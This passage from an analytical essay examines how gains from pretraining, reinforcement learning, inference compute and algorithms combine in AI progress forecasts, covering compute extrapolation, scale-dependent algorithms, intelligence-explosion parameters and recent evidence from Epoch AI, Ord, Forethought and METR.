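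Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year. At that rate, a 30-fold cost increase would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Distillation, more concise reasoning, better inference software and cheaper hardware all contribute to the fall. For instance, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

The decline in cost may slow, because very small models may never have strong general abilities however developers train them. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured decline may overstate the real one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped very fast, but notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. The price of matching last year's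 results can therefore fall even while the best new results still need long reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more tokens per task partly because they now complete larger tasks, not only because they reason for longer on the same problem. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than writing one function, even at the same efficiency. In a later analysis, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a human would cost. This share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. An analysis that treats all growth in tokens per task as inference scaling will therefore overstate how much inference scaling contributes.

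### Reasoning beyond the training limit

RL runs set a maximum length for each attempt. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving when given more compute per task than they used in training from models that keep improving. He calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning shows no compute extrapolation if it does no better with a million. The same distinction applies to other learned ways of using inference compute, such as having multiple agents work on a task together.

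Tillman sets the measured limit, H, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than H each. This is meant to keep a few unusually long training attempts from changing H much. Suppose a run includes a million tasks of 10¹⁷ operations each and one task of 10²¹. The large task takes just under 1% of the total compute, so H stays at 10¹⁷. With only 100,000 of the smaller tasks, the large task would take about 9% and raise H to 10²¹, so a single task can still change H substantially in a small run.

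Tillman proposes two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of H at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times H and no further, its ceiling is 20. This is different from the ceiling on the pass rate in an RL curve, which is a level of performance. The slope, p, compares progress beyond H with the trend below it:

performance at C = f(H) + p × [f(C) − f(H)]

C is the compute spent on a task at inference, and f is the curve fitted to results below H. Suppose a model scores 50% at H, and the fitted curve predicts 70% at 100 times H. Then p is 0.5 if the model actually reaches 60%, and zero if it stays at 50%.

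Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and *e3* provides independent support for this. It tested several models available in mid-2025 with 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training limits, and found almost no gain between 16,000 and 32,000. The test went only slightly beyond the training limits, but a model that gains nothing from twice the length is unlikely to gain much from ten times the length.

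According to Tillman, developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects higher ceilings in areas such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress and build on it. Managing long contexts better and using many agents could raise the ceilings further.

Researchers have also started to train models directly for extrapolation. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) applies RL to short stretches of reasoning and aims for performance that keeps improving over much longer ones. It defines extrapolation as performing better with a much larger test budget than with the training budget. This definition is yes-or-no, whereas Tillman's ceiling and slope measure how far the improvement continues and how fast.

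Outsiders can rarely check such claims for commercial models, because developers do not publish how much compute they spend per task in training. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that raising the compute limit in tests of AI agents changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can complete and the apparent pace of progress. But an agent could improve with a higher limit only because the old limit was below the one used in training. MIRI finds that, in every release period it examined, performance levels off after some number of tokens. This does not contradict Tillman either, since a model can extrapolate well beyond H and still eventually stop improving.

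### A joint law needs reasoning length in training

The benefit of inference compute depends on RL to a degree set by compute extrapolation, which is how well a model keeps improving when it uses more compute per task than it did in training. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, a tenfold increase in reasoning length adds about 19 points. Suppose a model follows this line up to its training limit and currently uses that much compute per task. The table shows the effect of raising its inference compute, its training limit or both tenfold, with the rest of its training unchanged.

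| Extrapolation slope, p | Inference only | Training limit only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 19 points | 19 points |
| 0.5 | 9.5 points | 0 points | 19 points | 9.5 points |
| 1 | 19 points | 0 points | 19 points | 0 points |

If a model can't extrapolate to reasoning longer than its training attempts, raising the limit on their length and adding inference compute help only when done together. If it extrapolates perfectly, it gets the full benefit of longer reasoning without longer training attempts, and the interaction disappears. The missing base-model result would similarly measure how well a model can use reasoning much longer than its training has prepared it for.

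A law whose only RL input is total compute would miss this effect. A developer can use ten times the RL compute for ten times as many attempts or for attempts ten times as long. More attempts may raise the score at every length of reasoning, while longer ones may extend the range over which inference compute helps. Khatri and colleagues found signs of this difference when a longer limit on reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A joint law therefore needs at least three inputs: the number of training attempts, their length and the amount of reasoning at inference.

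The exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute also changes at the training limit. The rate may be nearly constant below the limit, as Ord's comparisons suggest. If the model doesn't extrapolate, more tokens can't replace any amount of RL above the limit. A multiplicative law fitted only to results below the limit would then predict gains from longer reasoning that the model can't achieve until the developer trains it on longer attempts.

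## What forecasters assume when they combine the gains

Forecasters often measure AI progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one. Forecasters combine gains from different sources by adding the OOMs. This is the same as multiplying the underlying factors, since log(a × b) = log a + log b, so the total is right only if the gains multiply.

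### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this method in 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added another half. Together they would multiply effective compute by 10 each year, or by 10,000 from 2023 to 2027. He expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. He concluded from these trends that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

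He based the projection on the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, training compute rose by 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude, from 4 × 10²¹ operations to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, and algorithms contributed another 1 to 2. Together they raised effective compute by 4.3 to 6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20,000 to 1,000,000.

This sum is valid only if each improvement is worth a fixed multiple of training compute, regardless of the model's size and its other improvements. If a new architecture is worth 3 times the compute for a small model and 30 times for a large one, no single number of OOMs describes its gain. The categories also must not overlap, or the forecaster counts the same gain twice.

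Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the same arithmetic to divide the credit for past progress. In the March 2024 version, they estimated that algorithms had become about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years, and that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, accounted for a factor of seven. They gave it a fifth of the credit, since log 7 / log 20,000 is about 20%. That share makes sense only if the other innovations would still have multiplied efficiency by about 2,900 without the Transformer.

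In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues applied this kind of accounting to post-training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much extra training compute would bring the same benefit as each technique. The estimates were usually 5 to 30 times the training compute, according to a table in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the gains from two such techniques multiply, the pair is worth 25 to 900 times the training compute, but if the second mostly fixes the same weaknesses as the first, the pair is worth little more than one of them.

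### The assumption in newer forecasts

Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, better software then moves the line to the left by a fixed distance. Epoch AI calls this picture oversimplified because it assumes the old and new lines are parallel.

Other forecasters build the same assumption into their models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite two examples: *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI. According to Gundlach and colleagues, both assume that training efficiency grows smoothly and exponentially, regardless of compute. In its simplest form, this means

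effective compute in year t = C(t) × m^t

where C(t) is the compute of a training run and m is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The same m applies to a run of 10²⁰ operations and to one of 10²⁶.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* instead attributes half of recent progress to more compute and half to better software, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning and inference techniques. It then holds compute constant and simulates only the software half. This works only if software would have improved as much without the growth in compute. If part of the gain came from combining the two, the split depends on which one the forecaster counts first, as it did when Ord divided a reasoning model's gain between RL and longer answers.

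Even if the gains multiply, nobody knows the yearly factor well. The Epoch AI article gives a guess that software, including post-training, becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If the yearly rate stayed constant for three years, the total gain would be 8 times at the low end of that interval and 125,000 times at the high end.

Reasoning models are hard to place in these categories. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats the training of o1 as an algorithmic innovation because it did not take much more training compute. On two benchmarks, the gain was roughly equivalent to using 10 times the pretraining compute. A forecaster who lists this gain under algorithms and also includes the early growth in RL compute counts part of the gain twice. Some of the gain also depends on longer answers, so it belongs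 partly under inference.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, breaks the rule in another way. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, an efficiency gain of more than 30 times. But this gain can't multiply compute at the frontier, because distillation reproduces existing capability with less compute. If the best model so far took 10²⁵ operations to train, distilling it does not produce a model equivalent to one trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

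### Do algorithmic improvements multiply with one another?

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with small language models. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. For example, rotary position encodings, which mark each token's position in the text, made training 1.44 times as efficient as with the original method.

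They then replaced four components at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55 (0.55 OOMs), but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one (0.12 OOMs). The comparison with an LSTM, the kind of network researchers commonly used for language before the Transformer, shows a similar gap, with separate gains that multiply to 21.7 and a measured gain of 7.9.

The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, but both methods give less than the product. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the analogy of a Model T engine, which might work even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because it does not fit the other parts. Removing one modern component at a time would then exaggerate what each contributed.

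Forecasters rarely have measurements of a full set of improvements used together. If they multiply figures from separate papers, each measured against a different baseline, they probably overestimate the total. The experiments covered only pretraining, so they don't show how large the error would be for post-training techniques.

### Gains that grow with scale

The gain from an algorithm can also depend on the amount of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives one example where it does and one where it doesn't. Multi-query attention saves memory, which matters little in a small model but a lot in a large one. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, has helped models of all sizes.

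Gundlach and colleagues measured how the compute advantage of Transformers over LSTMs changes with scale. They trained models of both types, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law relating reducible loss to compute for each type. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern Transformers. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5.

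The four newer components, by contrast, hardly changed the exponent. The other large gain that depended on scale came from the Chinchilla rule, because Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule wastes more compute as models get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of total OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
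| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold. The remaining factor of roughly 170 is therefore available only to developers with far more compute. A forecaster who attributes the full 3,360-fold gain to algorithms and then holds compute constant would overestimate future progress.

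Multiplying separately measured gains tends to overestimate the combined effect of several algorithms. It underestimates the effect of combining a scale-dependent algorithm with more compute if the gains were measured at small scale. Adding orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to multiplying gains, could therefore come close to the right total because the two errors cancel, and then fail when one source of progress slows.

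The extrapolation is uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI, which discusses an earlier version of the results, finds scale dependence plausible but not proven. It also notes that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

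The table may also understate how much the gains depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. The essay also says that the gain from RL probably depends on scale, because RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, but it reports finding no conclusive measurement.

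### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with exponentially growing compute and never changes the algorithm. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice theirs.

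This matters for the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research would improve their own software ever faster without extra hardware. Many models of this process use a parameter r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r exceeds a threshold, usually 1, progress accelerates. When algorithms depend on scale, growth in compute inflates the numerator of r, so r looks too high.

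Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but argues that the error is probably small. He guesses that AI companies compare new algorithms with recent ones, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold.

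To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

Another of Davidson's made-up examples shows why frequent measurement helps. Suppose mixture-of-experts is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the gain follows a power law between these points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.3. A company that waits to measure the gain until its compute has grown a thousandfold would overstate the original gain by a factor of 2.2. If it measures when compute has only tripled, it would overstate the gain by about 13%. After the measurement, the new design becomes part of the reference model, and its later growth no longer counts as algorithmic progress.

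A small error can still change the outcome when r is close to its threshold of 1. If research inputs grew by 0.45 OOMs in the year of Davidson's first example, r would be 1.16 with the uncorrected gain of 3.3 and 0.88 with the corrected gain of 2.5. Epoch AI notes that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson's reply also covers only companies' own measurements, and he has no published data on how companies make them. It doesn't cover long historical estimates, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, which compare models across years of growth in compute.

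Scale dependence also bears on proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ operations, on the assumption that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match one that used 243 times as much compute with today's algorithms. If the rate at constant compute were half as large, measured in orders of magnitude, the factor would be about 16, and the cap would hold back progress for longer than the agreement's assumption implies.

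Past progress at constant compute may not be a reliable guide either. Larger training runs could open up useful algorithms that nobody could have found at smaller scale. Forethought therefore argues that scale dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely, depending on what becomes available.

### Why a small stage can grow quickly only once

Growth can slow even if the gains multiply. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 101 to 110, and a second raises it to 200, but a third raises it to 1,100.

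The table compares spending the extra compute on RL with spending it on pretraining. It assumes the multiplicative law and Ord's rough estimate that a millionfold increase in RL compute is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute is then worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute.

| RL compute | Total compute | Total multiplied by | Gain if the extra goes to RL | Gain if the extra goes to pretraining |
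|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 1.09 | 2.2× | 1.09× |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8 | 2.2× | 1.9× |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 5.5 | 2.2× | 10× |

Each step in RL multiplies effective compute by the same factor, but only the first step gives a large gain for the compute it uses. By the third step, the developer would gain much more by using the extra compute for pretraining. Given this factor, the best share for RL is 25% of training compute. Once RL reaches that share, compute for both stages should grow at the same rate.

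The change in growth rate can be abrupt. Suppose pretraining compute grows 4-fold a year and RL compute grows 10-fold every four months. Pretraining then adds 0.6 OOMs a year to effective compute and RL adds 1, so effective compute grows about 40-fold a year. RL compute catches up with pretraining compute after ten months. If both then grow 4-fold a year, RL adds only 0.2 OOMs a year, and effective compute grows about 6-fold a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would overestimate growth, even though the gains multiplied throughout.

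Epoch AI's 2025 *How far can reasoning models scale* reported that RL compute for OpenAI's models had grown tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. It forecast that if that pace continued, RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The size of this one-off gain depends on how much compute RL starts with relative to pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ operations for RL, or 20% of its base model's pretraining compute, which is much more than the 3.75% of GPU-hours reported for R1-Zero. The share was under 1% for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. If pretraining compute stays constant, RL compute can grow only 5-fold from a 20% share before the two are equal,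 but more than 10,000-fold from a share under 0.01%. However, the NVIDIA and Microsoft models had first learned from reasoning written by other models, so their low shares may not show how much RL a developer needs to advance the frontier.

### GPT-5 and the missing combination

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) applies the same argument to OpenAI's models. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million and post-training it cost $2 million. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give the same performance, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

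If the new methods are always worth 10 times the pretraining compute, applying them to GPT-4.5 would have given the equivalent of $2 billion of pretraining with the old methods. OpenAI did not do this. Epoch AI attributes the decision to the extra experiments and time needed to post-train a larger model, and to pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Without a model that combines GPT-4.5's pretraining with GPT-5's post-training, outsiders can't check whether the tenfold gain holds at the larger scale. The tenfold figure is also a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

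In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, because tripling it would soon mean almost tripling total training compute. Epoch AI thought that total training compute would then return to its earlier trend, unless developers ran short of good pretraining data or problems for RL training.

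Developers use only part of their compute for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If the final run took 10% of a company's research compute, making it 5.5 times as large would raise the total by only 45%. The company might be able to make one more large increase in RL compute, although larger runs may also need larger experiments.

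### What a capability index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It has risen faster since 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The faster rise has several possible explanations, so it doesn't show that RL and inference multiply the gains from pretraining.

Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before 2024 and by 15 afterwards. RL might have added 5 points a year regardless of the pretrained model's quality, or it might have made each improvement in pretraining worth 50% more. RL might also have contributed little while training data improved faster. All three explanations fit the same trend for the best models, because pretraining, RL, data and algorithms improved over the same years. To tell the first two apart, researchers could apply 2026 RL methods to a model with 2023 pretraining. If RL adds as many points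 to that model as to a newer one, the gains from pretraining and RL add on that index rather than multiply.

The scale of the index is also a modelling choice. Epoch AI assumes an S-shaped relationship between a model's capability and its score on each benchmark, so a gain of a given number of points on the index multiplies the odds of success on that benchmark by a fixed factor. Another scale could keep the models in the same order but count 15 points gained after 2024 as equal to 10 points gained before, which would make the rise look steady.

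Epoch AI suggests plotting either the index or the logarithm of METR's time horizon against compute in its graph of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines this horizon by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Either scale may give a straighter line than a benchmark score. But a straight line through successive released models would not show that the separate gains multiply.

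### Slowdown or continued growth

Ord expects compute to bring less progress than it has in the past. In October 2025, he estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase in RL compute, which he thinks would match one GPT generation, would make the total roughly a million times as large (about half that if RL and pretraining start equal). For Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this would require replacing every GPU with five data centres of that size and using five years of the world's electricity.

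He allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5, but thinks these limits delay the arrival of very capable AI. His cost argument holds even if RL and pretraining gains multiply, because it depends on how small RL was at the start. His forecast of slower progress also assumes that pretraining does not resume its growth and that better algorithms and data do not make up the difference. The second assumption is weak, since even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for software progress has efficiency doubling every year.

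Other forecasters expect progress to continue or accelerate because AI now helps with AI research. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data. The study found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of it.

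These findings are difficult to check. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own capability index, and Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, also reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The growth rate of total training compute alone doesn't rule out an effect from RL. In the example above, a tenfold increase in RL compute raised the total by only 9% but had the same effect as more than doubling pretraining compute.

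Ord predicted smaller gains from training compute, not from every source, so the METR result doesn't directly contradict him. But it is evidence against using his argument to forecast slower progress overall. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published two months before the METR study, Naam saw no sign of acceleration and estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Progress could double in speed and still fit that estimate, because AI can speed up research substantially without the feedback becoming self-sustaining.

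Noahpinion also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The multiplicative law also predicts rising costs. If every tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount, each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Progress then stays steady only while spending grows exponentially or software improves fast enough to replace some of that growth.
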